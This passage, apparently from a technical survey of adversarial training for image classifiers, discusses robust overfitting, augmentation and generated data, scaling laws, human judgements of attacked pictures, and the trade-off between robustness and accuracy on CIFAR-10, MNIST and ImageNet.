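Augmentation can even reduce ordinary accuracy if no classifier in the class fits the augmented data. Shao and colleagues imagine photographs of land birds on land and water birds on water. The class contains two classifiers, and both look only at the background. One ordinary example is enough to choose the right one. Augmentation that places every bird on both backgrounds makes the two classifiers fit equally badly, so the learner can no longer tell which background was natural. Robustness is no worse, because an attacker who could change the background would fool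 either classifier.

### Features shared by training and test inputs

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) prove that an actual training algorithm can make a network more robust. They assume that a picture consists of patches and that each class has both robust and non-robust features. Robust features, such as a cat's ear, are strong but appear in few patches. Non-robust features, such as the texture of fur, are weak but appear in many. The network has two layers, and training finds each perturbation with a single gradient step.

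In one of their simulations, each input has 16 patches. One patch contains the robust feature with strength 2, and the other 15 contain the non-robust feature with strength 1. An attacker can change each value by up to 1.2, which is enough to erase the non-robust feature but leaves the robust feature with a strength of at least 0.8.

Early in ordinary training, how fast the network learns each feature depends on the sum of the cubes of that feature's strengths. The sum is 15 for the weak feature and 8 for the strong one, so the network learns the weak feature first. The loss is then so low that further training does little to teach the network the strong feature. Li and Li prove that such a network classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but an attacker can fool it on almost all of them by replacing one class's weak features with another's.

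Adversarial training starts in the same way. But once the network relies on the weak feature, the attack starts to remove that feature from the training inputs, and learning it further no longer lowers the loss. The attack doesn't remove the strong feature, so the network keeps learning it. In the simulation, robust accuracy on test inputs stayed at zero until about the 150th pass through the data, then began to rise. Li and Li prove that, for large enough inputs, the final network is robust on every training input and on almost all new ones.

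Robustness carries over in this model because every input in a class, whether or not it was in the training set, contains the same strong feature. The theorem assumes that such features exist and are much stronger than the attack. Li and Li report similar learning patterns on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but they have not extended the proof to deep networks or to a multi-step search such as PGD.

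## Whether robustness carries over to new inputs: the experiments

In Li and Li's simulation, robust accuracy on new inputs began to rise late in training, but with real images it usually falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' PGD training on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, dividing the learning rate by ten after pass 100 and again after pass 150. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and dropped to 48.6% by the end, although the worst-case loss on the training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting.

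### A peak and then a decline

The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset and radius | Robust accuracy at its peak | Robust accuracy at the end | Ordinary accuracy at the peak | Ordinary accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
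| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On every dataset except ImageNet, ordinary accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so anyone watching only ordinary accuracy would have missed the drop in robustness. The ImageNet results are less reliable than the others because Rice and colleagues continued training a network that others had already published, and its accuracy varied widely from pass to pass.

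A weak inner search can't explain the decline, because the attack on the test pictures was the same kind of PGD search used in training. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting appears only on pictures held out of training.

The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy peaks. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, but its public code stopped training almost exactly at the peak, one pass through the training data after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%. When they stopped PGD training at its own peak and used the same attack as the TRADES paper, it reached 57.7%. TRADES had looked much better than PGD training because it was measured near its peak, while PGD training was measured after it had overfitted. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping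 could match virtually all the recent gains over PGD training.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy can inflate the reported result, but it made little difference here. With 1,000 training images set aside to decide when to stop, a ResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

Other remedies for overfitting did less. At the end of training, the ResNet-18 had 51.2% robust accuracy with Cutout, 50.9% with MixUp and 44.8% with a penalty on large weights, even after Rice and colleagues tuned each method. Smoother learning-rate schedules only smoothed the robust accuracy curve and lowered its peak. Wider networks were more robust both at the peak and at the end, but their robust accuracy still fell between the two.

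Adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures, with labels guessed by an ordinary classifier, did beat early stopping. In Rice and colleagues' experiment, the best checkpoint reached 59.8% accuracy. Accuracy still varied a lot between passes and averaged 52.9% at the end, so this gain also depended on stopping at the right moment.

### Moving the ball and searching inside it

Data augmentation can do two separate jobs in adversarial training. One is to supply more starting pictures, and the other is to choose the worst version of each. With a random augmentation a, such as a crop, the full objective is

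$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \mathbb{E}_a\left[\max_{x' \in S(a(x_i))} L(\theta, x', y_i)\right]$$

where the symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over random choices of a. CIFAR-10 training commonly pads each picture by 4 pixels on every side and cuts a random 32-by-32 square out of the result, which allows 81 positions. Shifting a detailed picture by even one pixel usually changes some values by far more than 8/255, so the crops lie outside each other's norm balls. The crop decides where the ball is, and the inner search then looks for the worst point in it. More crops can help robustness carry over to new pictures, but they do nothing to improve the search.

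This distinction clears up an apparent conflict about CutMix. When Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues used it as the only augmentation, without an inner search, it made networks easier to attack. Rebuffi and colleagues used it to supply starting pictures for TRADES, and it made networks harder to attack. But it did so only in combination with weight averaging, which keeps a running average θ′ of the parameters and uses that average at test time:

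$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.999, parameters from 1,000 steps ago count about 37% as much as the latest ones. Parameters from the point of peak robustness therefore count for less as training continues, and in Rebuffi and colleagues' plots the averaged model also lost robustness after the learning rate dropped. They reasoned that averaging should help most when successive versions of the network are about equally robust but make different mistakes.

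Rebuffi and colleagues tested this with MixUp. Without averaging, MixUp's robust accuracy peaked well below that of plain cropping but did not decline afterwards. With averaging, MixUp overtook plain cropping. CutMix had a higher peak and no decline, and it did best of all. They also found that the versions of the model that were averaged together had similar overall accuracy but disagreed on individual pictures. The effect resembles the vote in Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorems, but averaging parameters is not the same as counting votes and has no such guarantee.

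CutMix raised the robust accuracy of a network with 36 million parameters from 54.4% to 57.5%, with weight averaging in both cases. The standard deviation over ten runs was less than half a percentage point. With a network of 267 million parameters, robust accuracy reached 60.07%.

More varied augmentation does not always improve robustness. AutoAugment and RandAugment, which apply combinations of operations chosen to improve ordinary accuracy, raised it but lowered robust accuracy. Even CutMix lowered the smaller network's robust accuracy by a point when the training data already included 500,000 extra images, though it raised the larger network's by 0.7 points. A network must fit the ball of perturbed images around every added image, and the smaller one probably lacked the capacity.

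### Pictures from a generator

An augmented picture still looks much like the one it came from. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much this matters. They took 10,000 pictures from each of several sources and found each one's nearest neighbour by visual similarity. The neighbour could be a CIFAR-10 training picture, a test picture or another picture from the same source. BigGAN and DDPM in this table are image generators, and the last column gives the gain in robust accuracy from adding the source to the training of the 36-million-parameter network:

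| Source | Nearest to a training picture | Nearest to a test picture | Nearest to its own kind | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 95.9% | 0.3% | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| CutMix | 84.0% | 4.5% | 11.5% | 3.1 points |
| BigGAN | 11.5% | 10.5% | 78.0% | 1.6 points |
| DDPM | 21.8% | 20.2% | 58.1% | 6.3 points |
| Extra photographs | 30.1% | 29.2% | 40.7% | 8.6 points |

MixUp and CutMix mostly fill in the space around the training pictures. BigGAN's pictures cluster together, which suggests they are too alike or too far from real ones. DDPM, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, produces the pictures that come closest to behaving like new photographs.

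DDPM was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, so it added no new photographs. Yet a network trained only on a million DDPM pictures was more robust than one trained only on the 50,000 originals. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that generated pictures fill the gaps between real ones more densely. A good generator has learned how pictures of a class can vary, and the classifier learns some of that variation from its output. Combining DDPM pictures with CutMix raised the larger network's robust accuracy to 64.20% with no outside data, seven points above the best earlier result under that restriction. Half a million real photographs still helped more at the time, raising the same network to 66.56%.

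Later generators and larger collections of generated pictures have widened the gain considerably. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of generated pictures in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained the same network for 1,000 passes each time, drawing on a pool of 50 million pictures from a newer diffusion model:

| Share of generated pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
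|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The loss, search and radius were the same in all four rows, so the 17-point difference in robust accuracy comes from the starting images. Some of the difference is probably due to robust overfitting in the first row, because Wu and colleagues always used the final checkpoint. They still got strong results in the other rows, which shows that early stopping matters much less when data are plentiful.

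### The best results so far

Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 since 2020 has come with more generated data and more computation. These are accuracies under AutoAttack or a similar combination of attacks:

| Network | Year | Added pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix | 2021 | None | 87.3% | 60.1% |
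| Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix and DDPM | 2021 | 1 million generated | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | Generated, number not given | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The 2024 network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It has 366 million parameters and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. In April 2026 it was still first on RobustBench, ahead of a network with a higher AutoAttack score.

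That second network is the same one with an operation from *MeanSparse* (2024) added after training. For each channel of values in the network, the operation replaces any value close to the channel's average with the average itself, which is meant to block small adversarial changes. The modified network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%. But the operation is flat around the average, so it masks the gradient. When the attack used Athalye and colleagues' technique of ignoring such an operation when computing gradients, accuracy fell to 73.10%. This is slightly below the unmodified network's 73.71%, so the apparent gain was an artifact of the test.

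Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% under AutoAttack with a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and relates them to each other. They trained it for 10,000 passes. Counting 50,000 pictures to a pass, that is 500 million pictures, which would take about 43 hours at their stated speed on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. The new architecture explains little of the gain. A smaller transformer trained for 2,000 passes reached 71.31%, barely above the 71.07% of the best 2023 network, and the rest came from a larger model and longer training. Nobody has tested the 74.97% figure with a stronger attack tailored to the network, as was done for MeanSparse.

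Recently the leaderboard has changed slowly. In 2026, Bunzel took 98 CIFAR-10 networks at this radius from it, all dating from 2018 to 2024.

On ImageNet, at the usual radius of 4/255, Rice and colleagues observed a peak robust accuracy of 37.3% under PGD in 2020. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 47.60% under AutoAttack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) beat the previous record by 11.4 points, which implies at least 59%, using a very large transformer trained on DataComp-1B, a set of more than a billion images from the web. Smaller networks remained competitive, with Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L among the leaderboard's 24 highest-ranked ImageNet entries in February 2025. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that both were adversarially trained for 300 passes over the data with strong augmentation.

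### More data without a worst-case search

These results don't show whether a huge dataset would make a model robust without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained without it on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. The attacks, which used no gradients and had no norm limit, included random colour changes, patterned masks laid over the picture, pasted objects, blur and noise, and drawings in place of photographs. The attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that an attack turns into errors, fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data.

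Larger datasets usually go with larger models, however. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the attack success rate in percent was

$$137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{pictures}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

so ten times as much data was worth less than half a point and a model ten times as large was worth 12.5. The exact split is uncertain, because the 36 models also differ in architecture, training method and the quality of their data. The most robust of them, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected pictures, far fewer than some of its rivals used.

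These experiments don't measure robustness in a norm ball, because they use random changes and fixed masks, which are much weaker than a search for the worst case. The study suggests that collecting more data is a poor substitute for the inner search, but it is weaker evidence that more data helps little when combined with that search.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

How much further more data and larger networks could take adversarial training is the question behind Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, and in nearly all cases the network saw each picture only once. They also varied the quality of the pictures, which they measured by FID, a distance between generated and real pictures that is zero for a perfect generator. For N parameters, D pictures and an FID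 of F, their fitted formula for the loss on attacked test pictures is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network gets larger, and the second shrinks as the amount of data increases. The third is a floor that stays the same however large the network or dataset is, but better images can lower it.

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million pictures (some of them repeats) with an FID of about 1.65. For this network, the three terms are roughly 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. They convert the loss L to accuracy with the linear formula 1.2575 − 0.7496L, which gives about 74%. The measured accuracy was 73.71%.

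By this formula, further scaling can remove less than half of the remaining loss. Halving the first two terms together would take more than 300 times as much computation and add about 5 points of accuracy. With unlimited data and an unlimited network, accuracy would level off near 84% at the current data quality and near 90% with a perfect generator. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human level, also about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data. That is several hundred million times what their best network used, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

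The plateau is a long extrapolation, since none of the networks tested got much above 74%. A second formula that fits the same experiments has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the limit at about 87%. Both formulas also describe only one family of networks and one training method, and changing either could change the compute estimate.

The formulas are more reliable within the range Bartoldson and colleagues tested, where they showed that earlier record-holding networks were too large for the amount of data they trained on. Using the same amount of computation as a 2023 network with 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy, the team trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%. This agrees with Schmidt and colleagues' theorem that robustness can need far more examples than ordinary accuracy does.

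### People and the attacked pictures

A limit near 90% could come from a flaw in the formula or from some attacked pictures no longer showing what their labels say. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their own research group the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. On average, the three gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked pictures, about 25 percentage points less than for the same pictures before the attack.

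If people also classified the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is very close to the predicted plateau, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The attack was aimed at the network, so the figure does not measure human robust accuracy, and an attack aimed at people might do more damage. Roughly a third of the human errors also occurred on the unaltered pictures, which are small and sometimes hard to make out.

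Bartoldson and colleagues then added GPT-4 as a fourth judge and counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this test, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect changed the picture to show a different animal or vehicle. The other invalid pictures showed nothing recognisable.

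Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap between them stays at about 17 points. Changed labels account for a little over a quarter of the network's failures, and the other 1,902 are pictures the network should have classified correctly.

The inner search can produce invalid pictures during training as well. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that could pass for either a horse or a dog after ten steps of PGD at the usual radius. Standard adversarial training still labels it a horse.

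## Label changes inside the set and the cost in ordinary accuracy

Standard adversarial training relies on the fourth premise, that the true label is the same throughout the perturbation set. Where this premise fails, two training pictures with different labels may share a perturbed version, and no network can give that version both labels. If the training data contain no such pair, a network can fit every perturbation set and learn some wrong labels while the training loss stays low.

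### Two examples with overlapping sets

Suppose the inputs are points on a line, with one training example at 0 labelled A and another at 1 labelled B. At a radius of 0.6, the set around the first example runs from −0.6 to 0.6 and the set around the second from 0.4 to 1.6, so both contain the point 0.5. If the network gives A a probability p at that point, the worst-case loss is at least −ln p on the first example and at least −ln(1 − p) on the second. The average of these two bounds is lowest when p is one half, so the average worst-case loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A loss that high gives no guarantee of robustness. At a radius of 0.4 the sets don't overlap, and a classifier that switches from A to B at 0.5 is robust on both examples.

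With three classes, it also matters whether all the sets share a point. Dai and colleagues consider three equally likely examples, each from a different class, and a classifier that may randomize its answers. If each pair of sets overlaps but no point lies in all three, the classifier can be right half the time by splitting its answers evenly between the two labels in each overlap. If all three sets share a point, it can be right at most a third of the time.

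### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each picture to the nearest training picture of a different class. Sets of equal radius start to overlap when the radius reaches half the smallest distance, which the last column gives for pairs of training pictures.

| Dataset | Attack radius they compare with | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Radius at which training sets first touch |
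|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The CIFAR-10 sets first touch at a radius of about 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. The usual MNIST radius is larger, at 0.3, but is still below the radius at which the MNIST sets would touch. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes) leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and a few very noisy images.

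Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues also prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. This classifier measures how far an input is from the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. If the classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker moves a member of class A by less than r, the input is still less than r from A and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still picks A. They conclude that the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy in image classification comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

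The theorem requires a gap between all possible members of different classes, but the table covers only pictures in the datasets. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that closer pairs must be too rare to affect accuracy on the test pictures.

Training may also be unable to find a robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this with a task in which the sign of one input value gives the label, so a linear classifier quickly reaches perfect accuracy. The other values also determine the label, but through an arbitrary function on the corners of a hypercube. A robust classifier has to learn that function, and with 20 such values the hypercube has about a million corners.

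### Changing what the picture shows

MNIST contains only a small sample of the pictures people would read as a 5, and an attacker can draw a 5 that isn't in the dataset. The distances between MNIST pictures therefore can't be used to determine what the pictures in between show. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered MNIST digits so that people would read them differently, while keeping the changes within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 or 0.4.

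The researchers altered test digits in two ways. A program compared each of 100 digits with slightly rotated and shifted digits of other classes, and used the nearest one as a guide for the alteration. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original.

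| Method | Success at radius 0.3 | Success at radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

The extra 0.1 probably matters so much because it halves the contrast that an attacker can leave between a digit and its background. An MNIST digit is white (1) on black (0). At a radius of 0.3, an attacker can dim a stroke to 0.7 and brighten its surroundings to 0.3, which leaves a contrast of 0.4. At a radius of 0.4, the contrast can fall to 0.2, so the stroke almost disappears.

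At a radius of 0.3, no two MNIST training digits from different classes have overlapping sets, yet a person could change about a quarter of the digits into something else without leaving their sets. The separation that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured shows that a network can fit the sets, but the labels it learns there may still be wrong.

Even a mathematical guarantee of robustness can be misleading here. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that other researchers had certified as robust on 87% of MNIST test digits at radius 0.4. On the 50 digits edited by hand, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about as often as random guesses would. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the network would keep giving the original label. On the 100 digits made by the program at the same radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and matched people's labels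 63% of the time.

Adversarial training made this kind of error more common. On the program's successful alterations at 0.3, an ordinary network matched the new label people chose in 33% of cases, and a network trained with PGD at 0.3 never did. That comparison uses only about 20 digits, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at various radii up to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on these digits.

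Networks can learn such wrong labels and still do well on the test set because some features predict the label in MNIST but not in general. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, even after changes of 0.4, but it is a poor predictor of whether people will read a shape as an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

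There is less evidence about photographs, though some of it concerns radii at which the sets don't overlap. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, just below the 27/255 at which the sets around training pictures first touch. They also cite an ImageNet cat that came to look like a printed shower curtain, another ImageNet class, after a change of 16/255. Even at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from their small human study that roughly 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fit their labels.

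### Why a better distance is hard to build

Tramèr and colleagues show two alterations of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that is hard to see. Both changes have an ℓ2 length of 19. An ℓ2 ball around the photograph that is large enough to include the harmless noise also includes the pineapple, and training on that ball would treat "goldfinch" as the correct label for the pineapple.

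A distance that matched human labels perfectly would avoid this. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every picture is closer to all pictures with the same label than to any picture with a different one. They prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, we could classify any new picture correctly by finding the nearest example, because that example would always have the right label.

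This rules out a perfect distance measure, but an imperfect one can still be useful. Alignment requires any two cat pictures to be closer together than any cat picture and dog picture, while adversarial training only needs the label to stay the same within a short distance of each training picture. A small enough radius can meet this requirement for nearly all pictures, but it excludes many changes that wouldn't alter the label.

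### Training at a radius where some labels change

Addepalli and colleagues set out to train CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation radius of 16/255, where some perturbed pictures look unchanged and others start to resemble another class. In one of their examples, a perturbed frog looks partly like a deer, but standard adversarial training keeps the label "frog". They blame such conflicts between label and appearance for the large drop in ordinary accuracy at this radius.

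Up to 12/255, their method trains in much the same way as TRADES. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of training step:

1. The first kind looks for perturbations that raise the loss without changing what people see. The inner search maximises the loss minus a penalty based on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that matches human judgements better than pixel distances do. The network then learns to give the perturbed picture the same output as the original.
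2. The second kind uses an ordinary gradient search, which may change what the picture shows. The network learns to match a weighted average of its outputs on the original picture and on a version perturbed at least as far as the full radius allows.

Suppose the network gives "frog" 90% and "deer" 5% on the original picture, and 20% and 70% on the heavily perturbed one. Weighting these predictions by 0.8 and 0.2 gives a target of 76% frog and 18% deer, so the network may become less certain as the picture becomes less clear.

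They compared the full method with a version that lacked both the LPIPS penalty and the averaged target:

| CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary accuracy | Gradient attack, 8/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 | Square Attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two changes | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| Full method | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |

The two changes raise ordinary accuracy by three points and slightly improve robustness at 8/255. At 16/255, they lower accuracy by 2.2 points against the gradient attack but by less than one point against Square Attack. Gradient attacks on a robust network tend to produce pictures that resemble another class, while Square Attack's random changes usually don't alter what the picture shows. The figures therefore fit the idea that part of the lost "robustness" came from predicting the original label for pictures it no longer described.

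However, nobody checked those labels. Addepalli and colleagues used the network's own prediction in place of human judgement because asking people during training would be too slow. They also found that low-contrast pictures change apparent class at smaller radii than high-contrast ones, so any single radius will be too large for some pictures and too small for others.

### A feature that is right 95% of the time

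Conflicting labels can lower ordinary accuracy even when the network learns the data distribution perfectly. Tsipras and colleagues show this with an example in which each input belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of d weak features equals the class times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

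With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature barely predicts the label. Averaging all of them reduces the noise to 0.01, a third of η, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean of every weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03, which gives the features the same distribution as those of the other class.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy on these data. The reasoning goes as follows:

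1. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. The classifier is wrong on only 1% of all inputs, so it is wrong on at most a fifth of that 5%. When the strong and weak features disagree, it therefore follows the weak ones at least four times in five.
2. The attacker reverses the weak features on the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right. These inputs now look just like natural inputs of the other class whose strong feature is wrong.
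3. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four times in five, and this time they are wrong. It stays right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19% of all inputs. Any accuracy it keeps on the other 5% costs it more on the 95%, so it can't exceed 19% overall.

If a classifier has at least 95% ordinary accuracy, its robust accuracy is at most 19 times its ordinary error rate. A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy. One that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, and Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier produces this classifier. Robustness then lowers ordinary accuracy by more than four points, however much data we have.

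The example works because the true label isn't constant within the set. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues object that the example's classes overlap, unlike those in real image datasets, and that the attacker's radius must be at least the distance between the two classes' average weak features. Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, a trained network may get some of its accuracy from fragile features that adversarial training stops it from using.

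### Conditions under which robustness costs nothing

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml prove that there is no trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy for some kinds of transformation. Suppose that we can divide all pictures into separate groups, each containing the slightly rotated and shifted versions of one scene, and that the probability of each label is constant within a group. The best prediction is then the same for every picture in a group. A classifier that makes this prediction minimises ordinary loss, and an attacker who stays within the group can't change its answer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising the worst-case loss therefore minimises the ordinary loss too.

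Norm balls overlap, so they don't form separate groups. On a line, a ball of radius 0.1 around 0 overlaps the ball around 0.1, which overlaps the ball around 0.2, and so on. A model that gives a single answer within each ball must therefore give the same answer along the whole line, unless the data leave a wide enough gap. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who may rotate every picture by up to 30° in either direction, because those sets overlap too. Its prediction is still fairly accurate for rotations and shifts. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, ordinary accuracy was 94.6% after ordinary training and 95.0% after worst-of-10 training.

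Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues argue in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that the cost in ordinary accuracy can come from having too little data. In their example, a linear model predicts a number from three inputs, and many choices of weights fit the training data. The learner picks the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

Let the true weights be (1, 0, 2). From the single training input (0, 0, 1), with target 2, the learner gets (0, 0, 2), so only the first weight is wrong. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1, changes the learned weights to (½, ½, 2), the smallest that fit both examples. The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was right, is now off by ½. If the first two input coordinates vary independently around zero with variances of 1 and 10, adding this correct example raises the average squared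 error from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. One more example that separates the first two weights would eliminate the error.

Their remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled pictures. An ordinarily trained network labels them, and a second network then trains robustly on all the pictures. For linear prediction without noise in the targets, they prove that this gives robustness at no cost in ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reduced the cost but did not remove it:

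| Training | Unlabelled pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

With the same pictures available to both methods, the gap in ordinary accuracy shrinks from 7.9 points to 4.6. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found further signs that ordinary accuracy is lower partly because the network handles new pictures poorly. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of unperturbed training pictures correctly but only 83.5% of test pictures. On SVHN, they combined TRADES with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Ordinary accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

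Experiments seem to conflict on how the amount of labelled data changes adversarial training's effect on ordinary accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy by less as the CIFAR-10 training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved ordinary accuracy when data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when they used more data. Both findings could be right, because Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical model by other researchers in which, for a weak attacker, the reduction first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero.

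*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, outside a special case, adversarial training on two classes with overlapping bell-shaped distributions loses a fixed amount of ordinary accuracy even with infinite data. But *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes an earlier proof that, as the radius of the perturbation set shrinks to zero, adversarial training approaches a classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error. If several classifiers tie for the lowest error, it approaches one with the shortest boundary between the classes.

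### The size of the cost today

Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models in 2026. The figures for the gaps are averages in percentage points:

| Dataset and radius | Ordinary accuracy of robust models | Gap to an ordinary model of the same or similar design | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to the best, ten most robust models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
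| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 17.9 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.2 |

The comparison between similar designs better measures how much ordinary accuracy is lost through robust training, because the best ordinary models also differ from the robust ones in architecture and other training details. About half of its pairs match only approximately. Using only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points and changes the others by less than a point. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training pictures per class as CIFAR-10, so its larger gap fits the finite-data explanation, though its classes are also harder to tell apart.

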